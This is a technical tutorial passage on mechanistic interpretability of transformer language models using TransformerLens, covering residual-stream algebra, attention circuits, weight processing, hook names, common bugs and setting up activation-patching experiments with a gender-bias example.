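# Mechanistic interpretability of language models with TransformerLens

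## What mechanistic interpretability looks for inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. A language model takes a piece of text and outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training automatically sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a model to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

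The field began with research on image classifiers. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI introduced much of its vocabulary in 2020, and a group at the AI company Anthropic that included Olah applied the approach to language models in 2021. Many later studies of openly available models have used TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda, a former member of the Anthropic group, created in 2022. The library records the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and lets the user change them.

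### One prompt through GPT-2 small

OpenAI's GPT-2 small, from 2019, is very weak by current standards, but it runs on a laptop and shares its basic design with much larger successors. It is a decoder-only transformer, so the computation at any token position can use only that position and the ones before it. The configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a vector of 768 numbers at every token position.

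A tokeniser first splits the prompt "Hello world" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an ID number, here 15496 and 995. The space before "world" is part of the second token. Adding a space before "Hello" changes its number to 18435, so the model receives a different input. Anyone comparing a model's behaviour on two prompts has to watch for such unintended differences in tokenisation.

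The model then looks up each number in its embedding matrix, W_E, a table with 768 values for every token. It adds to these values a second vector of the same length that depends only on the token's position, first or second. The resulting two vectors, one per token, are the start of the residual stream, which is the running vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

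Twelve layers follow, each with the same two steps. First, twelve attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. A head can draw on both tokens at "world" but only on "Hello" at "Hello". Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the 768 values by one matrix to get 3,072, four times the width of the stream, which Modular's *Step 01* tutorial gives as the usual GPT-2 setting. It passes each value through a nonlinear function, GELU, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768. The 3,072 values in the middle are the layer's neurons. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors: the better the incoming vector matches a neuron's pattern, the more of that neuron's output vector the MLP adds to the stream.

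Before each of these steps the model normalises the vector it is about to read:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 values, and γ and β are learned weights, one of each per coordinate. Layer normalisation makes training more stable but complicates the arithmetic of interpreting the model. Subtracting μ and applying γ and β are fixed operations, so Elhage and colleagues fold them into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves only the division by σ, a single number that changes with the input.

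After the last layer, the model normalises each 768-value vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get 50,257 logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. "Hello world" yields two sets of logits, one for the token after "Hello" and one for the token after "world".

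### Why the residual stream is a sum

No component overwrites the residual stream. Each one adds a vector to what is already there, so the vector at a given position after the last layer is

x_final = token embedding + position embedding + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs

or 158 vectors in all, if one leaves aside constant bias terms. The usual description of attention hides this, because it stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the product equals a sum of separate products, one for each head. The stacked version runs faster on a chip. The separate version is the one a person can reason about.

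Much of the field's toolkit relies on this algebra. Multiplication by W_U distributes over a sum, so once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, each of the 158 terms makes its own contribution to every logit. The sum also connects distant components. Layer 9, for example, reads a total that still includes the output of layer 2. If W_O¹ is the matrix with which an earlier component writes to the stream and W_I² is the matrix with which a later one reads from it, the product W_I² W_O¹ describes the extent to which the later component picks up what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

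The individual terms need careful handling, however. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons and 144 heads all communicate through 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in the models they studied that some neurons and heads serve to erase what earlier ones wrote, so a large term from an early layer may be cancelled before the output. There is also no reason to expect any one of the 768 coordinates to stand for anything, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers call this having no privileged basis. The MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because GELU acts on each of them separately.

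### The two halves of an attention head

Given the vector x_j at each position j, an attention head computes its output in three steps:

1. It forms a value vector for each position, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. For each position i, it mixes the value vectors according to the attention pattern A, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. It converts the mixture into a vector for the residual stream, h(x)_i = W_O r_i.

The entry A_ij is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and each row of A adds up to 1. For "Hello world" the pattern is a table of two rows. The first has to be (1, 0), because "Hello" has nothing earlier to draw on, and the second is (a, 1 − a) for some a between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues collapse the three steps into one expression:

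h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, indicates that A acts across positions while W_O W_V acts on the vector at each position. The pattern itself comes from

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

where W_Q produces a "query" from the position that receives information and W_K a "key" from each position that could supply it. The better a query and a key match, the more attention passes between them. (GPT-2 also divides the scores by 8, the square root of the head's width of 64, and blocks attention to later positions.)

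The four matrices therefore occur only in two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it copies from them into the residual stream. Both products are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so each head reads from and writes to only small subspaces of the stream. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two products separately with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to store all its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen. If the model has no MLPs and normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

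The separate roles of a head's QK and OV matrices are easiest to see in one-layer models without MLPs, where multiplying these matrices by the embedding and unembedding gives results in terms of tokens. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of every attended token on every logit. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind", and also handles "keep … at bay". The OV output depends only on the token "keep", so it has to raise both "mind" and "bay" in both contexts, and the model gives undue weight to "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Someone testing the model from outside might notice these mistakes but would have trouble explaining them without examining the matrices, which show the cause.

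Such heads do a lot of copying. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, or of similar tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model pick the right pronoun. These heads are worth examining to find out why a model writes "she" after "nurse".

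Even a one-layer model is understood only in a limited sense. Elhage and colleagues argue that no algorithmic mystery remains in such a model, but acknowledge that it still contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. A second layer makes the model harder to understand because its heads can use the output of the first layer's heads. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, arise this way.

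### Features, edges and circuits

The terms for describing such findings come from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. They define a feature as a scalar function of the input and identify it with a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Less formally, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the gender of a word. The standard example for language is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender were a direction. A strict definition of a feature has been hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition* and warn against settling on one too early.

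Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. In one of their examples, simple curve detectors in an early layer feed a better curve detector in a later one, and the positive weights between them lie along the shape of the curve. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write the network as a graph G = (V, E) and a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, which should be the smallest one responsible for a given task.

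In InceptionV1, an edge joined units in adjacent layers. In a transformer, an edge can run from any component to any later one because the residual stream is a sum. The nodes are often whole attention heads and MLPs. With these nodes, and separate edges into each head's query, key and value, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Proposing a circuit means claiming that a small subset of these edges accounts for some behaviour. A drawback of the coarser nodes is that a head may take part in several unrelated computations, and an edge between two heads does not specify what information passes along it.

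Single neurons are a finer unit of analysis, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The same network has a dedicated car detector, whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference is a smaller problem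 when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; as they became sparser, it stored more of them. Toy results cannot establish how far real language models work this way, but the hypothesis led researchers to search for feature directions, mainly with sparse autoencoders, instead of studying neurons one at a time.

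### The aim, and the contrast with testing outputs

Olah and colleagues based the programme on three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can understand them; weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand; and similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They took the format from Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, published in 1839, and pointed out that his third was badly wrong. Their own third claim, universality, had the least evidence, which they called anecdotal and which consisted mainly of two kinds of low-level detector that turned up in several image classifiers.

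Researchers disagree about how much mechanistic interpretability depends on universality. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, argue that without it the effort to understand language models would be all but doomed, because each network could solve the same task in its own way. Olah and colleagues thought the research could continue without universality by concentrating on a few models that matter to society. Their view seems more reasonable, at least for practical work, since someone auditing a model for bias is studying that particular model and can accept findings that do not transfer to others.

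They also proposed a standard of proof borrowed from natural science: a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later drew a similar comparison with biology, because a model's mechanisms, like an organism's, emerge without anyone programming them. Elhage and colleagues stated the practical purpose most clearly. They hoped to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. They acknowledged that they were still far from this goal. The models they studied had at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer (in GPT-2 small, roughly 4.7 million of the 7.1 million weights in each layer).

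The more common way to examine a model is through its outputs. A tester interested in gender bias can give it thousands of sentences about nurses and engineers and count the pronouns. This requires no access to the weights and measures the behaviour that users see. The tester can also change one word at a time to learn which words the answer depends on. Two widely used explanation methods refine this idea. LIME perturbs an input and fits a simple linear model to the results around one prediction, and SHAP estimates the contribution of each part of the input from many combinations of parts. Sawant and Krejčí observe that these methods only measure how sensitive the output is to the input. Two models could give the same answer to every test sentence but compute it differently, and then give different answers to a sentence that wasn't tested.

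Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to find out whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes.

### Where TransformerLens came from

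In 2021 Anthropic had an internal tool for reading and changing a model's activations. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with named "probe points" throughout a model. A researcher attaches a function to one of these points. The function receives the activation there and either saves it or returns a replacement for the model to use, so switching off a neuron takes only a few lines of code. Garcon worked on models too large for a single machine, and the interpretability team came to use it for nearly everything. But its implementation depended closely on Anthropic's own code and hardware, and the company published only a description of the tool.

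Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic and was doing independent research by the time of his 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. In the project description of TransformerLens, he recalls that after leaving Anthropic he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Excellent free software, such as Hugging Face's and DeepSpeed, existed for running or training models, but very little existed for examining their internals. Researchers could already reach the activations of small models in notebooks through hooks in PyTorch, the framework in which many of these models are written, but doing so was inconvenient. According to the *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation, common implementations make weights fairly easy to extract and activations much harder. Nanda's library therefore attaches a hook to every notable activation, through an interface he credits largely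 to Garcon. He also wanted to open the field to people outside the large companies, and argued that many of its important problems need only a small model and an online notebook.

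## Loading a model and reaching its activations

To attach a hook, TransformerLens needs a fixed name for each activation, but every model family on Hugging Face has its own code. GPT-2's code keeps its layers in a list named `transformer.h` and computes queries, keys and values with one combined matrix. Other families use different names, and many have three separate matrices. The library's older class, HookedTransformer, deals with these differences by rebuilding every model in one common form. The newer class, TransformerBridge, runs the original Hugging Face code and adds hooks to it.

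### From HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge

HookedTransformer loads published weights into a single implementation inside the library. Nanda first called the library EasyTransformer. A researcher can write an experiment for GPT-2 and run it on another model by changing only the model name. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* notes that code general enough for every model is difficult to read. A more serious drawback was that someone had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug.

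Bryce Meyer became the main maintainer in 2024. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reported that missing models were among users' most common complaints, and listed a general wrapper for Hugging Face models as one of several possible remedies. With version 2.0, the project committed to semantic versioning, under which only a new major version may remove features. It also dropped a recently added class for sparse autoencoders in favour of a separate library, SAELens.

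The project eventually chose the wrapper. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced TransformerBridge on 17 April 2026, after more than a year of work. For each architecture, a short piece of code called an adapter matches the parts of the Hugging Face model to a standard set of components. For GPT-2 it identifies `transformer.wte` as the token embedding, `transformer.h` as the list of layers and `lm_head` as the unembedding. The library then places hooks with the same names around these components in every model. Loading looks much as it did before:

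```python
# Version 2
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2", device="cpu")

# Version 3
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
```

At release, the bridge covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families. Coverage has grown quickly since then. depscope's *transformer-lens*, a page that tracks Python packages, lists a version 3.1.0. TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a later copy of the project's repository, lists more than 15,000 models in over 140 families. Its change log lists Anthropic's Claude as co-author of one batch of more than twenty new adapters. Larson had planned to automate adapter writing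 this way.

The maintainers haven't verified every model on the list. They check an adapter by comparing its outputs with the original model's, but they registered several of the largest models, including MiniMax-M2, without this check because it needs bigger hardware. The function `check_model_support` reports separately whether the library supports a model and whether the maintainers have verified it.

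The bridge also lost some features. TransformerLens' migration guide lists four loading options as removed: `n_devices`, which splits a model across several graphics processors; `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum input length; `first_n_layers`; and `move_to_device`. The guide is out of date on the first two, which appear in the loading function's current signature in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. The bridge can't start a run partway through the model, because the Hugging Face code controls the loop over layers. To continue from an edited residual stream, a researcher has to run the whole model and use a hook to replace the stream at the chosen layer.

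HookedTransformer works throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. The bridge is therefore the better choice for new work, though there is little reason to convert a project that is nearly finished. When existing work is moved to the bridge, one change can alter results without producing an error.

### Weight processing

By default, HookedTransformer rewrites a model's weights as it loads them. The rewritten model gives the same output probabilities but is easier to analyse. TransformerBridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face published them unless the user asks for the same treatment:

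```python
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The first step folds the learned weights of layer normalisation, γ and β, into the linear layer that follows, as Elhage and colleagues did. Write z for the centred and rescaled vector (x − μ)/σ, and W and B for the linear layer's weights and bias. (TransformerLens treats activations as row vectors, so the matrix stands on the right.) Multiplying out gives

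(z · diag(γ) + β)W + B = z(diag(γ)W) + (B + βW)

The library therefore replaces W with W_eff = diag(γ)W and B with B_eff = B + βW, and removes γ and β from the normalisation step. The linear layer's output stays the same, but a researcher now sees W_eff instead of W, and the activation just after normalisation is z alone.

Suppose that z = (1, −1), γ = (3, 1), and the column of the unembedding matrix for "she" is (2, 2). Ignoring biases, the model's logit for "she" is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. Multiplying z by the raw column gives 2 − 2 = 0, which wrongly suggests that z contributes nothing to the logit. Multiplying z by the folded column, (6, 2), gives the correct answer of 4. This is why TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends compatibility mode for direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into the contributions of separate components, and describes the results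 from raw weights as wrong. The error occurs because the usual calculation leaves out γ, which is correct only if the library has already folded γ into the weights.

The next step, `center_writing_weights`, changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that each vector it writes has a mean of zero. A component that used to write (3, 1, 2) now writes (1, −1, 0). Every component that reads the stream first normalises it, subtracting the mean before computing σ, so both vectors become (1.22, −1.22, 0) and the rest of the model receives the same input. However, the length of the written vector has fallen from 3.74 to 1.41, so a graph of how the residual stream grows from layer to layer will look different.

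Centring the unembedding, the third step, does change the logits. It subtracts from each row of W_U that row's average over the whole vocabulary, which lowers or raises all 50,257 logits at a position by the same amount c. Softmax cancels the shift:

exp(l_i − c) / Σ_j exp(l_j − c) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

With a vocabulary of three tokens, centring would change logits of 5, 3 and 1 to 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities and the difference of 2 between the first two logits stay the same. Centring makes individual components easier to interpret. Without it, a head that adds 3 to every logit appears to strongly promote whichever token the researcher is studying, even though it has no effect on the model's prediction.

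HookedTransformer also folds away the bias that each head adds to its value vectors. A head's attention weights at any position add up to 1, so this bias contributes the same constant whatever the head attends to. The library sets it to zero and adds the constant to the output bias of the whole attention layer:

b_O,new = b_O + Σ_h b_V,h W_O,h

This step can affect experiments as well as readings. Setting a head's mixed values to zero in the raw model removes the constant along with the rest of the head's output. In the processed model, the constant is part of the layer's bias, so it remains. The same experiment can therefore give different logits in the two models, even though they give the same logits without the intervention.

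Some of these steps depend on the model's design. Many newer models, such as Llama, use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. The mean therefore affects the components that read the vector, and removing it would change the output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* specifies that the folding function should leave out the biases and the centring for RMSNorm. The softmax argument also fails for a model that squashes its logits before the softmax, because squashing can turn equal shifts in the logits into unequal ones.

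Old and new results can therefore disagree even when both are correct. Attention patterns, output probabilities and the logit difference between two answers should match up to rounding error, but single logits, the lengths of residual stream vectors and the effect of switching off a head may differ. A paper that reports any of the latter needs to give the library version and state whether compatibility mode was on.

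### Reading and changing activations

The simplest way to see inside the model is `run_with_cache`, which runs it once and returns both the logits and a dictionary of activations:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("Hello world")

logits.shape                               # (1, 3, 50257)
cache["blocks.5.hook_out"].shape           # (1, 3, 768)
cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"].shape  # (1, 12, 3, 3)
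```

The first dimension is the batch, here a single prompt. The second dimension of the logits is 3 because TransformerLens puts a start-of-text token before the prompt's two tokens, "Hello" and " world". Layer numbering starts at zero, so `blocks.5` is the sixth layer.

To change an activation, the user passes `run_with_hooks` the name of a hook and a function that returns the replacement. This example switches off head 4 in layer 7:

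```python
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
baseline = model("Hello world")

def switch_off(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 4, :] = 0
    return z

edited = model.run_with_hooks(
    "Hello world",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.7.attn.hook_z", switch_off)])
```

The tensor at `hook_z` holds each head's mixture of value vectors, r_i in the earlier formula. Its dimensions are batch, position, head and the 64 components within each head. The baseline has to come from the same model in the same mode, since compatibility mode shifts the logits. Copying an activation from one prompt into another works the same way, and the library has helper functions that repeat this across layers and positions.

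Version 3 renamed most hooks so that nearly every component has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`. The table lists the main hooks, with activation shapes for one prompt of n tokens in GPT-2 small.

| Activation | Version 3 name | Older name | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | `embed.hook_out` | `hook_embed` | (1, n, 768) |
| Residual stream entering layer i | `blocks.{i}.hook_in` | `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_pre` | (1, n, 768) |
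| Queries (likewise `k` and `v`) | `blocks.{i}.attn.q.hook_out` | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_q` | (1, n, 12, 64) |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_pattern` | same | (1, 12, n, n) |
| What the attention layer adds | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` | `blocks.{i}.hook_attn_out` | (1, n, 768) |
| Residual stream after attention | `blocks.{i}.ln2.hook_in` | `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_mid` | (1, n, 768) |
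| Neurons before GELU | `blocks.{i}.mlp.hook_pre` | same | (1, n, 3072) |
| What the MLP adds | `blocks.{i}.mlp.hook_out` | `blocks.{i}.hook_mlp_out` | (1, n, 768) |
| Residual stream leaving layer i | `blocks.{i}.hook_out` | `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post` | (1, n, 768) |
| Logits | `unembed.hook_out` | none | (1, n, 50257) |

One entry in the table contradicts the project's own guide to hook names. The guide, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, but these were different tensors. `hook_attn_out` was the vector that attention adds to the residual stream in that layer, and `hook_resid_mid` was the whole stream after that addition, including the embeddings and the output of every earlier layer. The code reference, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*,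 correctly maps `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, because the input to the normalisation step before the MLP is the full stream.

The mistake is easy to miss because both tensors have the same shape. Someone who follows the guide and replaces `attn.hook_out`, intending to replace the stream, will change one layer's contribution and leave everything else from the earlier layers in place. The effect will probably look too small. A short test on GPT-2 shows which tensor is which:

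```python
import torch

total = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"] + cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_out"]
torch.allclose(total, cache["blocks.5.ln2.hook_in"], atol=1e-4)
```

Pythia, GPT-J, Phi and some other models have no `hook_resid_mid`. Their attention and MLP both read the residual stream as it enters the layer, and the model adds both outputs to the stream at the end of the layer, so there is no intermediate stream to record.

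The documentation is also inconsistent about when the older names work. The migration guide presents them as available on any bridge, whereas TransformerLens' *The Hook System* says names such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` depend on compatibility mode. Using the new names where they exist avoids the problem and is safer in the long run, since Larson mentions the old names as candidates for removal in version 4.

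### How much memory a cache needs

With no further instructions, `run_with_cache` keeps every activation that has a hook. For "Hello world" this is trivial, but an attention pattern has an entry for every pair of positions, and its size grows with the square of the prompt's length. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens. At four bytes per number, its attention patterns for one prompt of that length take

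12 layers × 12 heads × 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 603,979,776 bytes

or about 604 MB. The model's 124 million weights take only about 500 MB. The attention scores before softmax have a hook of their own and need another 604 MB. By comparison, the residual stream leaving all 12 layers takes 38 MB. Eight such prompts in one batch would need nearly 10 GB for the scores and patterns alone, while a single prompt of half the length would need a quarter as much as the full one.

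Few experiments need all of this. The `names_filter` argument limits the cache to chosen hooks:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    long_prompt,
    names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("attn.hook_out"))
```

Setting `stop_at_layer` ends the run at a chosen layer, which is useful for experiments that concern only early layers. Setting `device="cpu"` moves the cached activations from the GPU to ordinary memory, but this makes the run much slower, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*. The older class also has a `pos_slice` argument that keeps only certain token positions, which helps when only the last one matters.

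By default, the library doesn't store each head's output separately, to save memory. In GPT-2 small, storing these outputs means keeping 12 vectors of 768 numbers per position in each layer instead of one, which adds about 453 MB for 1,024 tokens. A user who needs them can call `set_use_attn_result(True)`.

### Errors that produce plausible numbers

Most setup mistakes don't stop the program. They return tensors of the right shape with the wrong contents.

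PyTorch attaches hooks to the model itself, so a function added with `add_hook` keeps running on every later prompt, even after the experiment that needed it is over. If the researcher later adds a corrected version of the function, both versions run. The usual sign of a leftover hook is that a supposedly unmodified run gives different logits from a freshly loaded model, or that an effect grows each time the same notebook cell runs. `run_with_hooks` and `with model.hooks(...)` blocks remove their hooks when they finish. By default, `reset_hooks()` clears any that remain except those the user marked as permanent. In experiments with gradients, the hooks have to stay in place until the backward pass has finished.

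TransformerLens adds a start-of-text token by default, even for models trained without one, such as GPT-2. Attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing useful to attend to, and without a spare token there they tend to lose information about the first real word. But the extra token moves every word one place to the right. In "Hello world", position 0 no longer holds "Hello", and code that assumes it does will read or edit the wrong activation. The same error occurs when a researcher tokenises part of a prompt to count its tokens without setting `prepend_bos=False`. TransformerLens stopped adding the token by default for the BLOOM models in version 2.9.0, so an upgrade could change results for those models. According to the current reference for `generate`, the setting has no effect on text generation, so generated text may come from a different input than the cached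 activations. Passing the same token IDs to `generate` and to the function that caches activations prevents this mismatch.

When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, the tokeniser pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens so that they fit into one rectangular tensor. HookedTransformer puts this padding on the right by default, so `logits[:, -1]`, which people often use to get the next-token prediction, returns a prediction made after a dummy token for all but the longest prompts. The shorter prompts then get strange answers, which a researcher can detect by running one of them alone and comparing the results. Finding the last real token in each row fixes this, as does padding on the left with the correct attention mask, but it's simplest to choose prompts with the same number of tokens, which later comparisons between positions need anyway.

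Tokenisation can spoil a test of bias. Suppose an experiment compares the logits of " she" and " he" after the prompt "The nurse said that ", which ends with a space. Both tokens begin with a space of their own, so both are unlikely continuations, but the comparison still returns a number. An occupation that the tokeniser splits into two pieces also causes trouble, because an edit at one position affects only part of the word. `to_str_tokens` prints the pieces of a prompt, and `to_single_token` raises an error if a word isn't a single token. Checking every prompt and answer with these functions takes seconds.

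Lower precision saves memory but increases rounding error. Between 64 and 128, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so two raw logits in that range that differ by 0.2 may come out as equal or 0.5 apart. Exactly equal logits on many prompts, or differences that are all multiples of a fixed step, suggest this kind of rounding. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, and a tiny error can change its choice. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half-precision tests of Mixtral, the absolute error of the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the default model. It recommends either skipping weight processing or using higher precision. For small models, 32-bit numbers should be the default, because they use little extra memory and remove one possible explanation for an odd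 result.

Finally, the logits may differ from those of the same model in Hugging Face. The most likely reasons are compatibility mode and the start-of-text token, so the comparison should begin with raw weights and identical token IDs. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* also recommends 32-bit precision and "eager" attention on both sides. Eager attention is the plain implementation, and faster versions can hide bugs. If a small gap remains, repeating the run in 64-bit precision helps to identify the cause, because rounding error almost vanishes while a gap caused by a bug stays about the same size. The researcher can then compare the two models layer by layer to find where they first diverge.

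Such bugs do occur. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, compatibility mode shifted log probabilities by as much as 0.03 because the adapter gave some biases the wrong shape. After the fix, the gap fell below one millionth. The project's routine checks had missed the error because the settings in use skipped the only tests that turn compatibility mode on. For VaultGemma, compatibility mode moved logits by 9.6 even with every processing step disabled, and the maintainers excluded the model from that part of the tests. A "verified" label is therefore good evidence for a model with raw weights and weaker evidence for the same model in compatibility mode. A user can test the processed version directly:

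```python
tokens = model.to_tokens("The nurse said that")
before = model(tokens).log_softmax(dim=-1)
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
after = model(tokens).log_softmax(dim=-1)
print((before - after).abs().max())
```

This test requires a freshly loaded model, and the result should be no larger than rounding error. Weight processing is mathematically guaranteed to leave the probabilities unchanged, so a larger result indicates a software bug.

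### Other ways to reach the same activations

TransformerLens is a convenience built on PyTorch's own hooks. Without the library, a researcher can load GPT-2 from Hugging Face and call `register_forward_hook` on `model.transformer.h[5]`. This works with any PyTorch model that fits on the available hardware, and it avoids questions about weight processing. But the researcher has to learn each model's module names, remove the hooks by hand and find another way to reach values computed inside a module. Attention patterns are often hard to get because fast attention code never stores them in full. Plain hooks are enough for one measurement on one model, but they become tedious when an experiment covers every head or several model families.

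nnsight, which David Bau's group at Northeastern University develops, is better suited to very large models. The user writes ordinary-looking Python inside a tracing block, and the library turns it into a set of operations to carry out during the run. It can execute them locally or send them to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service that hosts open-weight models on its own hardware. A researcher with a laptop can in this way examine a model with hundreds of billions of weights, provided that the service hosts it. nnsight generally keeps each model's original module names, so code often needs changes when it moves from one family to another. Mistakes can also be harder to trace, because the code doesn't run line by line in the usual way.

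pyvene, from Stanford, concentrates on interventions. The user describes in a configuration which component to change, at which positions and how, and can save that description and share it with others. Interventions can have parameters of their own, which the library trains, for example to find the direction in a layer that carries a particular piece of information. It also handles recurrent and other non-transformer networks. For someone who only wants to look at a few activations, the configuration is more work than a short hook function.

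TransformerLens runs on the user's own machines. Current versions of the bridge can split a model across several GPUs, and the loader also accepts a Hugging Face model that the user has already quantized. The main advantages of TransformerLens are its uniform names, its processed weights and the many tutorials and published experiments that use them. These make it the easiest tool to start with for GPT-2 small and other models that fit on one machine, while nnsight is more practical for models that don't.

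## Choosing prompt pairs and a measure

An experiment that replaces an activation needs a value to put in its place and a number that registers the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x[S ← h]))

Here f(x) is the model's output, x[S ← h] is a run in which the values h replace the activations of S, and M reduces an output to one number. The researcher chooses both h and M, and usually takes h from a run on a second prompt. The result then concerns only the difference between the two prompts, as measured by M.

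*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another and measuring the change in output. Copying from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that represent its language. Neither experiment would find a component that detects a statement about a location, because that component does the same thing for both prompts in each pair.

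The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt is a matched prompt that leads to a different answer.

### From a question to a pair of prompts

"Does the model link nurses with women?" could mean that it prefers " she" to " he" after "The nurse said that". But a model that prefers " she" by the same margin after every occupation has no particular association with nurses. Conversely, suppose that the logit of " she" minus the logit of " he" is 0.5 after "nurse" and −1.5 after "engineer". The preference after "nurse" is slight, yet changing the occupation moves it by 2. The better question is therefore whether the preference changes with the occupation, and this supplies the second prompt:

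```python
clean = model.to_tokens("The nurse said that")
corrupted = model.to_tokens("The engineer said that")
assert clean.shape == corrupted.shape

she = model.to_single_token(" she")
he = model.to_single_token(" he")

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[:, -1, she] - logits[:, -1, he]).mean()
```

The prompts need the same number of tokens so that an activation copied from "said" in one prompt replaces the activation at "said" in the other. Equal length alone doesn't guarantee this, but the TransformerLens function `get_token_position` returns the position of a given token, which makes it possible to check the alignment. The answers have to be single tokens because the model's output at the last position scores only the next token.

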